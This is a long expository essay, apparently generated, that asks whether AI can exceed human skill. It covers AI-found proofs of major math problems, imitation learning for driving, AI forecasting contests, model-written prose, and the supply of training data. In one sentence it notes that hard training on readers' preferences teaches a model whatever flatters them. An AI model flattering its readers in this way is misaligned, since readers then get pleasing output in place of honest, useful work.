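The work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion tokens, roughly the length of a million books, and the whole effort cost several million dollars. People therefore managed the search closely, but by OpenAI's account, the insights that people passed between groups came from the agents' own work.

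### Keeping what the checker accepts

In Lean, each step of a proof must follow by fixed rules from axioms, definitions or earlier results. A small program called the kernel checks every step, and the result does not depend on who wrote the step or whether it resembles published work.

This allows a system to build an argument that it could never have written in one attempt. Suppose a proof has 50 intermediate results, called lemmas, and a model has a 10% chance of proving each one correctly. Its chance of proving all 50 in a single attempt is one in 10⁵⁰. If it can check each lemma separately, keep the proofs that pass and retry the rest, it needs an average of 500 attempts. Developers can also train the model on the proofs that passed, as they do with programs that pass tests, and the averaging bound does not apply here either. The hard part is choosing lemmas that are both true and useful,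 and Lean can help only with establishing that they are true.

A search may use Lean mostly at the end. OpenAI's agents found their argument first, and a second model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean and verifying it. During a search, tests that take less work can eliminate bad ideas. In August 2026 a member of Anthropic's staff asked Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line. A proof would tell mathematicians a great deal about how the prime numbers are distributed. One copy of Claude coordinated the work for 54 hours and gave written instructions to others. According to a log that Anthropic published, the coordinating copy also required a control case, a similar function for which the hypothesis is known to be false. An argument that works just as well for that function must contain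 a mistake.

About 650 ideas failed. The search did not prove the Riemann hypothesis, but it raised the share of zeros known to lie on the critical line to at least 67.2%, according to Scientific American.

When Alpöge announced a proof of the full hypothesis on 20 November, he released it only as Lean code, in 175,187 files with about 17 million lines. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein spent the next day checking it. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reports that every file compiled and that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written kernel also accepted the proof, which guards against a bug in Lean's own kernel. Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intend by the Riemann hypothesis, so Rubinstein also explains why it does. Within five days a team at Anthropic had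 used Claude to cut the proof to about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of its original length.

A readable version took longer. Rubinstein's own guide ran to 265 pages by 22 November and still took 13 statements from the Lean code without proving them. On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Jack Thorne talk about the proof, as Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports. For at least a few weeks, mathematicians knew the theorem was true before they could properly explain why. That would be impossible if the model had restated an argument people already understood. Tao regards this as a real loss, because he considers solving a problem only a stand-in for the main goal of understanding.

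### Whether the ideas were already there

A defender of the ceiling argument can still reply that the decisive ideas were in the training data or the prompts. In a weak sense this is true of all mathematics, since theorems follow from axioms in textbooks. Mathematics is therefore a poor field for the coverage version of the argument. The more interesting claim is that the models only combined already published methods, and many mathematicians agree with much of it.

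The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is the best example, because specialists have studied its proof in detail. The hypothesis is weaker than the full Riemann hypothesis, since it only keeps the zeros at least a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie, but most known consequences of the full hypothesis follow from it. Mathematicians had long expected a proof to require new concepts. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the proof required none and instead revealed unnoticed connections between old ones. Alexander Dunn, whose own techniques the proof uses, calls it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

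In Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, Tao describes a smaller result in similar terms. People had always begun the problem with the same standard moves, but ChatGPT used a formula that was well known in related areas and that nobody had thought to apply there. Jacob Tsimerman, who helped to write a companion paper on the unit distance result, told Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that AI has an advantage beyond knowing all the methods, because it can follow a long and unpromising path further than a mathematician would. For the unit distance result, the path led to a complicated high-dimensional construction that few people would have attempted without some sign that it would work.

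The November proof of a Navier–Stokes blowup without an outside force also took a route that experts had expected. Tao (2026) explains in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the idea is to compute an approximate flow that repeats its own pattern at ever smaller scales, and then prove that an exact solution lies close to it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis seems to draw on a huge amount of modern number theory. Alpöge, who had been preparing for the problem since his student days, also contributed a good deal. By his account, he chose the general approach, which adapts an older proof of an analogous theorem, and Claude supplied crucial steps that astonished him.

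The 3-SAT algorithm is clearer evidence of what a model can do alone. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that an internal Claude model found the core of its version on 16 October without human input, ten days before OpenAI released its own. The paper's web page lists 92 references and says that people understand "some parts" of it. Two companies' models reached the same result at nearly the same time, which suggests that the published literature had made it possible to find, though no person had found it.

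Quanta Magazine reports that AI found a mathematical object that was impossible according to an influential 1996 paper. Mathematicians now think the paper was wrong. It is unclear whether the model had been exposed to the paper, but it did not restate the accepted view.

"Recombination" seems a fair description of much of this work, but it does not imply a low ceiling. A great deal of human mathematics also consists of applying known methods where nobody has tried them, and there are far more untried combinations than published results.

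### The dispute over Navier–Stokes

The suspicion that a model had seen the answer is most serious for Navier–Stokes. Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent about a year extending Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method with the help of language models, including OpenAI's. On 15 August they obtained a blowup with a smooth force for the Euler equations, and by a week later had verified it in Lean. OpenAI began its search on 1 September, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. Buckmaster and Alpöge published on the night of 7 September, earlier than they wanted to, and OpenAI announced its result about 12 hours later.

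Buckmaster says that hardly anyone else was pursuing the version with an outside force, and that a model given only the problem statement would not arrive at it in a few days. He had also been putting drafts into Codex. He says he doesn't know whether OpenAI used them, and he accuses nobody. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before the pair published it. It says that it assigned agents to all four versions of the problem, and that its proofs differ considerably from the pair's. It first said that it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models, but that this was unlikely. It later said that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). Axios wrote in *OpenAI's historic math solution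 overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) that the dispute raises the question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work.

Outsiders cannot inspect the training data, so they cannot settle this. But people certainly gave some help. OpenAI concedes that the rumour started its search, and a rumour that a problem has been solved is useful in itself. Both teams also relied heavily on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published work, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, calls those two the heroes of the story.

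The dispute matters less for the ceiling argument than for the question of how much OpenAI's model achieved without help. Even if the drafts leaked, they did not contain the final theorem. Buckmaster and Alpöge had only an unverified proof for a somewhat easier version of Navier–Stokes. Language models had also written much of their Euler proof, so any leaked ideas would have come partly from AI. The Euler blowup is somewhat better evidence of what the model achieved without help, because OpenAI's agents found one with no outside force, which the pair had not yet done.

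### How the predictions came out

Barreto's prediction failed within the year, at least for the Millennium problems. OpenAI has not published the design of its internal model, so a new architecture is possible, but the company doesn't mention one in its account of the proof. Barreto may have been right that models mainly combine known ideas, but he was wrong to assume, as many mathematicians did, that the hardest problems could not be solved that way. These systems also had other training, tools and thousands of agents working together, so whether a model could have solved the problems by imitation alone remains untested.

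Wolf's essay has a mixed record. He wrote that models had not produced new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts, but the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis did something very similar 19 months later. He was right that AI would soon produce impressive formal proofs, but wrong about their elegance. Alpöge and Buckmaster called their first AI-written proof the worst write-up in the history of mathematics.

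His main claim, that such systems would not start scientific revolutions, is untested. It has no deadline, and people had posed every problem in the table above, some more than a century ago. Claude's result on the zeros is a small exception, since it answered a question related to the one its user had asked. Proofs are also weak evidence about Patel's example of a medical cure, which no checker can verify without a trial.

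Some expert remarks that sound like failed predictions were narrower than that. In August 2026 the number theorist James Maynard said there was "no pathway" to the Riemann hypothesis itself from the approaches in Claude's work on the zeros. The proof came three months later by a different route, so he may well have been right. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who later helped verify the proof, made no prediction when he said he would not want to meet an AI that could prove the hypothesis (Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve*).

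Fortnow has made a prediction that is still open. In 2022 he wrote that AI was a long way from filling in the details of his informal proofs, and in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) he admits that he failed to imagine it finding the proofs itself within five years. He has stopped guessing what AI will prove next, with one exception. He believes that P versus NP, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check, requires new techniques that AI "won't come up with on its own". A proof by AI would refute him only if people had not supplied the decisive technique, and judging by the arguments over Navier–Stokes, that could be hard to establish.

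## Driving, forecasting and writing: skills without an instant check

A proof checker can reject a bad step within moments, but no program can do the same for a lane change, a forecast of next month's election or the first page of a novel. Most risky lane changes end without a crash, the election is weeks away, and readers may never agree about the novel. Systems that learn these skills therefore rely more on human examples than systems that write proofs do, so the ceiling argument ought to be strongest here.

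### Why copied driving goes off course

In *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018), the driverless-taxi company Waymo trained a network to imitate expert drivers, using 30 million examples from about 60 days of driving. The network received a view from above with the road, traffic lights and other vehicles already marked, so it did not have to interpret camera images, and it predicted where the car should go next. Even so, the researchers concluded that pure imitation was not enough. When a vehicle was parked at the side of a narrow street, the network would get stuck or hit it instead of edging past.

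The main difficulty is that a driver's actions determine what the driver sees next. A small steering error moves the car away from the centre of the lane. Good drivers are rarely off-centre, so the training data has few examples of how to get back, and the network's next action is likely to be worse.

Suppose a network driving a car has a one-in-a-thousand chance, every tenth of a second, of making a mistake it can't recover from. On average it will spend about 5% of a ten-second drive off course, but 37% of a 100-second drive. If it corrected every mistake within a tenth of a second, it would be off course only 0.1% of the time, however long the drive. The problem is that the training data doesn't include enough examples of drivers correcting mistakes, and data from more skilful drivers includes even fewer because they make fewer mistakes.

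A network can also learn the wrong cue from recordings of good driving. In the recordings, a car near a stop sign is already slowing down, so a network that is given the car's recent motion can learn to predict the stop from the slowing and ignore the sign. When that network drives by itself, nothing prompts it to start slowing, so it never stops. Bansal and colleagues hid the past motion in half of the training examples so that the network would learn to use other cues.

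The researchers also created examples of mistakes by taking a recorded path, moving its midpoint by up to half a metre, turning the car by up to 60 degrees, and drawing a smooth path back to the driver's actual route. Some of these paths hit other vehicles or left the road, which never happened in the recordings, and the training objective penalised the network for doing the same. With these additions, the network drove a real car through turns, stop signs and traffic lights. The researchers thought merging into traffic might still require reinforcement learning.

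### Practising in a simulator

In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Lu, Fu and colleagues at Waymo trained a driving network on recordings from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second pieces. They rewarded it for imitating the recorded driver and penalized it for coming within about a metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road. They relied on imitation for the other aspects of good driving instead of trying to define them.

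To find difficult cases, they trained a classifier to predict which recordings would lead to a collision or near miss if a Waymo planning program drove them again in simulation. The table shows results for networks trained on the hardest tenth. A failure means the car hit something or left the road.

| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% of cases | Failures, all cases | Share of the route covered |
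|---|---|---|---|
| Copying recorded actions | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation practised in the simulator | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Copying and reinforcement learning | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

On the hardest cases, the method that combined imitation with reinforcement learning failed 38% less often than the better imitation-only method. Over all cases it did no better, and it covered less of the route, so some of its safety may have come from driving timidly. Still, the results roughly fit the coverage argument, because reinforcement learning helped mainly where good examples were scarce.

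A simulator has to be realistic to be useful for training, but in this one the other road users repeated their recorded movements whatever the car did. Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures of the combined method and found that in 15 of them a replayed road user had run into a car that was no longer following the recording, where a real driver might have braked. The same thing happened in only 6 of 40 failures of the better imitation method.

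### Waymo's record on the road

According to Waymo's own analysis, its driverless cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same five metropolitan areas. The analysis covers more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026. The reduction amounts to 841 crashes, which implies that Waymo's cars had about 185, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers.

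The company chose the method and the benchmark, but an outside study reached a similar result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, however, Waymo had a higher crash rate than human drivers. According to Quartz, analysts also caution that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance.

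The average human crash rate includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a perfect copy of a sober, attentive driver would easily beat it. The record therefore shows that Waymo's cars crash less than people in general, but not that they drive better than the best people they learned from.

These averages did not show a weakness in how Waymo's driverless cars handled freeways. On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety". They had repeatedly driven into active work zones, and a widely shared video showed one trying to get past police who were holding back traffic, according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo then suspended freeway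 rides everywhere. It also reports that nobody was hurt and no car crashed, which is why injury statistics could not have revealed the problem.

Work zones and police traffic breaks are rare, and people handle them by understanding what the cones or patrol cars are for. The incidents look like the result of a gap in the cars' training data, similar to AI weather models' trouble with storms missing from their data. But public accounts don't establish what went wrong inside the cars, so the cause may not have been training.

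Waymo's published tests supported Bansal and colleagues' claim that imitation alone would not be enough. The broader claim, that a system that starts from human driving cannot be safer than human drivers, has failed on city streets, judged by crash rates. Those rates don't show how much of the safety comes from imitation, from reinforcement learning, or from sensors that cover every direction continuously.

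### Learning from questions with known answers

Forecasters eventually find out whether they were right, but waiting for the answers would make training very slow. Developers can use past questions instead. They choose events that happened after the model's training text ends, show the model only articles from before each event, and ask for a probability. A common way to grade the answer is the Brier score,

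(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the forecast and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. If the true chance is *q*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest when *p* equals *q*, so a model can't gain by exaggerating. Reinforcement learning can then strengthen the reasoning that led to good scores. A single article that gives away the result can spoil a question, because the model will learn to look for leaks.

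Outcomes, like the results of backgammon games, don't depend on anyone's opinion, so training on them can in principle make a model better than the forecasters whose writing it was trained on. But a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability was right, much weaker than a passed test is of whether a program works. Suppose every event in a set has a 70% chance of happening. Compared with a model that predicts 60%, a model that predicts 70% has a squared error that is 0.07 lower when the event happens and 0.13 higher when it doesn't. Its average advantage is only 0.01, and it takes about 340 unrelated questions before that advantage is twice as large as the typical random error.

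Forecasting systems also rely on more than training. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, Cassi AI's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, filters it, and combines forecasts from several models. Another company, Torchcast, adds models it trained itself. Better search may therefore explain much of the recent progress.

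### Contests with the best forecasters

In July 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models still couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He suspected they were the wrong tool, because they seemed poor at producing insights near the frontier of human knowledge. That November the computer scientist Peter Denning (2025), in *Forecasting*, advised readers to avoid language models for any job that requires reliable prediction. In the same month Toby Shevlane, whose company Mantic builds AI forecasters, told de Neufville in an interview in *Telling the Future* that within a few months it would no longer be clear that such systems were worse than human professionals.

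De Neufville described the evidence of the time fairly. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters*, Lu (2025) tested leading models on 464 questions. The models seemed to beat the human crowd but were significantly worse than superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accuracy.

The forecasting website Metaculus has run the most careful series of comparisons between AI and human forecasters. In spring 2026, 173 AI bots answered 297 questions about events in the following few months, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots. It then formed one team from the ten bots that did best on the other questions and another from the ten professionals. For each team's forecast, it mostly used the median of the members' forecasts.

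The score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to what happened. If the bots gave it 50% and the professionals 61%, the bots would score about −20.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
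| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson (2026) explains in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the summer result is a statistical tie. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The professionals still did better as individuals, taking the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. Shevlane's prediction therefore held.

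Combining forecasts helped the bots only up to a point. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08, far worse than the ten best. Most of the added bots were weaker, and they probably shared many of their mistakes.

In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before. The Cup is a weaker test of accuracy than the comparison with professionals, because it adds up points over many questions and so favours contestants that can research them all and keep updating their forecasts. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), written while the Cup was under way, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. But de Neufville had changed his mind about the models, and no longer thought it reasonable to doubt their insight, because they had since solved open problems in mathematics. He also now thought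 that people use judgment partly as a substitute for research they have no time to do. For one question, a bot had read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government files. De Neufville works with the company that built that bot.

By July 2026, several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on a benchmark called ForecastBench. Some of its questions come from prediction markets, and *Not So Fast*, a response by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that an AI anchored to market prices "will move when the market moves". This is a ceiling argument, since such a system would be copying the crowd. The objection is reasonable for ForecastBench. The benchmark's superforecasters had also last made predictions in 2024, so the organisers had to extrapolate. The objection is weaker against the Metaculus comparison, where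 the bots could not see the professionals' forecasts.

The claim that language models can't match the best human forecasters has proved wrong for the usual short-term questions, though nobody has shown that the models are better. The Economist's *Stižu superprognostičari* (2026) raises the possibility that the two are tied because both are close to the limit of what anyone can predict. De Neufville doubts that the bots have reached that limit, because they still make errors that look easy to fix, such as failing to read some web pages. Scott Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) describes the next challenge as a less familiar kind of question, about how one event would change the chance of another. Known outcomes are poor training data for these questions because the first event either happens or doesn't, so we never see what would have followed in the other case.

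### Whether models write average prose

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang applied the ceiling argument to prose in *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*, a 2024 essay in *The New Yorker*. He argued that a story contains thousands of choices and that a short prompt settles only a few. If the program fills in the rest by averaging other writers' choices, he argued, it will make the least interesting choices possible. He thought this explained why so much AI text is bland.

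At temperature 1, a model makes unusual choices about as often as people do, so its prose isn't average in this sense. A low temperature removes those choices, which helped the chess networks. In fiction, though, removing them may replace the best phrase on the page with a cliché.

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) ran a direct test in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*. Graduates and students of creative-writing programmes competed with three leading AI models to write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Then 159 readers, some of them experts, compared the passages in pairs without knowing which were written by AI. When the researchers only prompted the models, the experts strongly preferred the human writing, while other readers were divided.

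The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of individual authors. The experts now preferred the AI passages, by a wide margin for faithfulness to the author's style and a smaller one for quality. Detection software flagged 97% of the prompted passages as AI-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones.

This is a problem for Chiang's explanation, because the fine-tuning was itself imitation. Closely imitating one good author removed much of the blandness that Chiang attributed to imitating everyone. But the human competitors were also imitating someone else's style, in short passages. ChatGPT did this better than the humans, which doesn't show that it writes as well as the authors being imitated. No reader compared its output with those authors' own unpublished work, and a model that can write a convincing page may not be able to write a coherent novel.

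### Good texts that resemble each other

A reader can't tell from one passage whether the model would write nearly the same thing for everyone. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers compared time to either a river or a weaver. Models from different companies often gave very similar answers.

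Writing with AI can also make people's work more alike. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an experiment in which some writers of very short stories could ask a language model for ideas. Readers rated these writers' stories as more creative on average, particularly those by less creative writers, but the stories were more similar to one another than those written without the model.

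Pretraining may not be the main reason that writing with a language model makes people's essays more alike. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2024), Padmakumar and He had people write essays alone, with the original GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. Only InstructGPT made the essays significantly more alike. If the cause were imitation of the average, GPT-3 should have had the same effect.

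Training on preferences can make a model's writing more uniform. Suppose 60% of raters prefer plain prose and 40% prefer ornate prose. A model that imitated their choices would write ornate prose 40% of the time, but a model rewarded whenever a randomly chosen rater prefers its text does best by always writing plain prose. Developers usually penalise the model for moving too far from how it wrote before this training, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it.

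### What a preference can teach

Blind ratings are good evidence only of whether a particular group of readers prefers one text to another after a brief reading. The results depend heavily on the group. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, found that ordinary readers rated poems by GPT-3.5 above poems by famous poets. The researchers suggest that the AI poems were easier to understand. A poem that takes several readings to appreciate will do badly in a test that allows only one. Ratings of single texts also don't show whether a model repeats the same metaphor across many texts.

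Judging by expert readers' assessments, the prediction that models would write bland prose was right for 2025 models that were only prompted. It was wrong for short passages after fine-tuning, and it has not been tested on longer work.

Readers can recognise a better paragraph than they could write, so a model trained on their choices can learn to write better than they do, though their judgment still limits it. Hard training on those choices will also teach it whatever flatters them. A driving simulator has a similar weakness, since a car can learn to exploit simulated road users that never react, but its designers can compare the simulator with real traffic and correct it. Flattery doesn't help a forecasting model, because its predictions are scored against real events. But those outcomes arrive slowly and each gives little information, so developers need many questions, and they can't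 create more past events to ask about. Skills learned in mathematics or programming, where checks are quick and reliable, might carry over to all three fields, which would make their poor training signals less of an obstacle.

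## The prediction that text would run out

People have predicted that developers will use up the supply of human text by some date, because training sets have grown much faster than people write. The quantity version of the ceiling argument combines this with a second prediction, that AI will then stop improving or slow down sharply. Developers who train forecasting models can have a similar problem on a much smaller scale if they run short of past events to ask about.

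### How much text there is

The best-known estimates come from Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI. The first version of their paper, *Will we run out of data?* (2022), compared forecast demand for text with estimated supply. They projected demand both by extending the past growth of training sets and by calculating how much text developers would want for the computing power they were likely to have. Developers get the best results from more computing power by enlarging the model and the training set together, so a hundred times the computing power calls for about ten times the text. The researchers concluded that developers would probably use up high-quality text, such as books and scientific papers, before 2026, and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050.

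In June 2024 the team moved its predicted dates later. It estimated the usable stock of public text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The team based this estimate on the number of pages in Google's index and the average amount of text per page, adjusted for quality and for how many times a model can usefully train on the same text. If trends continued, developers would be using the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028.

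Two findings account for much of the change. Carefully filtered web pages had turned out to be at least as good for training as curated collections of books and papers, so there was less reason to treat high-quality text as a small separate supply. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) had also found that training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on an equal amount of new text, though further repetition soon stops helping. The usable supply therefore depends partly on developers' methods, and the projected date of its exhaustion can shift by years even if no new text is written.

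Meta trained its Llama 3 models of 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens. If the largest training sets doubled every year from that size, they would reach the estimated stock of 300 trillion in a little over four years. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a training set of 36 trillion tokens, about an eighth of that stock, and some of the text was written by other models. The leading American companies don't publish such figures, so outsiders can't tell how close they are to the limit.

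Villalobos and colleagues warned of a slowdown in AI progress, not a halt, if nobody found new sources of data or ways to learn more from existing ones. They thought model-written text might be one such source.

### The scare of late 2024

In November 2024 several news organisations reported that the slowdown had begun. According to The Information, OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and some OpenAI researchers thought it was not reliably better at tasks such as coding. Bloomberg reported similarly disappointing results at Google and Anthropic. Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to start his own company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off.

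He went further a month later in a talk at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. "Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end," he said. He argued that computing power was growing but data was not, because "we have but one internet". He suggested that agents, model-written text and more computation when a model answers might come next. His claim was about a training method, in line with what he had told Patel in 2023. He gave no date, and people can disagree about whether pretraining "as we know it" has ended.

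Disappointing gains don't necessarily mean that text is short. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use a standard formula for the pretraining loss *L* that a developer can reach with computing power *C*, measured in arithmetic operations:

*L* = 1070 · *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7

The loss cannot fall below 1.7, however much computing power is used, because text is never fully predictable. Going from 10²⁴ operations to 10²⁵ lowers the loss by about 0.06, and the next tenfold increase lowers it by only about 0.04. The formula assumes that the developer has as much text as it wants, so returns shrink even without a shortage.

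Gundlach and colleagues infer that cheap models will gradually catch up with expensive ones, because predicting human text requires a limited number of abilities and the largest models are already learning the rarer ones. This is close to a ceiling argument, but they apply it only to models that learn from a fixed body of human text. They are unsure whether it also applies to models that learn through reinforcement learning or from text they write themselves.

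### Training on text that models wrote

Model-written text could extend the supply indefinitely, unless training on it makes models worse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues warned of this effect, which they called model collapse, in *The Curse of Recursion* (2023), and later published a version of the paper in *Nature*.

Rare things go missing first. Suppose one sentence in 10,000 mentions a certain village, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 10,000 sentences. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the village. If none does, a second model trained only on those sentences would never learn that the village exists, and neither would any model trained on its output. Other errors accumulate too, because each model adds its own mistakes to those it inherited.

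Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement for the whole training set, trained the next model on the replacement, and repeated the process. Errors built up over the generations. The ninth-generation model responded to a prompt about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. But when the researchers kept a tenth of the original text in every round, the damage was minor.

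That second result matters more for forecasting, because developers don't throw away their old data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data in each round with adding to it. They worked out the mathematics for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If each round's data replaces the last, the error after *n* rounds is *n* times the error of the first model. If the new data joins a growing pool, the error is at most

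1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²

times the first model's. The terms shrink because the new data in round *n* makes up only one part in *n* of the pool. After ten rounds the error has grown tenfold in the first case and by no more than 55% in the second, and however many rounds follow, the sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Small language models trained on children's stories behaved in much the same way. Their loss rose when new text replaced the old and stayed about level when it was added.

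Neither experiment checked the model-written text before using it, though developers can. AlphaFold 2 improved by training on an earlier network's confident predictions, and programming models learn from their own programs that pass tests. In both cases, selection adds information that the model's raw output lacked. Text from a better model can also help. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar et al., 2023) trained a small model called phi-1 on about seven billion tokens, including a billion written by GPT-3.5. Phi-1 solved just over half of the HumanEval programming problems, which was very good for its size at the time. But it learned from a stronger model's text, so this result doesn't show that a model can improve by training on its own unfiltered output.

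The collapse prediction therefore held only for training that replaces most or all of the human text with unfiltered model output. Models have improved since 2023 even though developers have trained them on a web with more and more AI text in it, contrary to the broader fear that this text would make each new generation worse.

### Thirteen models and one test

For years, outsiders had to guess how pretraining was going from the quality of finished products. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's own measurements. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that AI progress comes mainly from training better predictors of a very large body of data, and that other techniques harness the resulting intelligence. He wants companies to adopt pretraining loss as a shared measure of that intelligence.

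*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) defines a model's loss as the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each actual next token in a test text, averaged over all the tokens. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026). This means that GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, and GPT-4 gave it 40%. OpenAI has since reached losses below 0.8. The model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics had a loss of about 0.76, which corresponds to a probability of 47%.

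METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how fast the loss had fallen across 13 models, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's internal code, which the company had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. They left an unreleased internal model out of the fit. Other reasonable ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

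The figure of 0.022 a year makes the earlier period look steadier than it was. The early drop of 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 accounts for more than all of that average rate, and the loss hardly moved afterward. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and that the improvement began with GPT-5.3. The ratio of seven is less informative than the size of the recent fall because the earlier slope is so close to zero. The loss fell by about 0.15 from GPT-4's level to 0.76, nearly twice the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

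### Better models at the same loss

If capability depended only on how well a model predicts text, OpenAI's models should not have improved from 2023 to 2025. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve and explained what such curves miss. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss is measured on the pretrained model, so the reinforcement learning that follows does not affect it.

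Kaplan compares the loss with AECI, an index of overall capability that Anthropic uses. The figures below are from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), an AI-written Japanese summary of the article, and the losses are approximate.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 predict code equally well, but o1, which was trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason before answering, scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicts code better than any other model in the table but scores 12 points below o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss, but their scores rise from 130 to 133 to 140.

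GPT-4.5 is the model OpenAI had code-named Orion, so the table also helps explain the gloomy reports about it in 2024. It scored ten points higher than GPT-4o, which also answered without long reasoning, so its pretraining had worked. It looked like a failure partly because o1 had already gained more by reasoning at length, at the same loss as GPT-4o.

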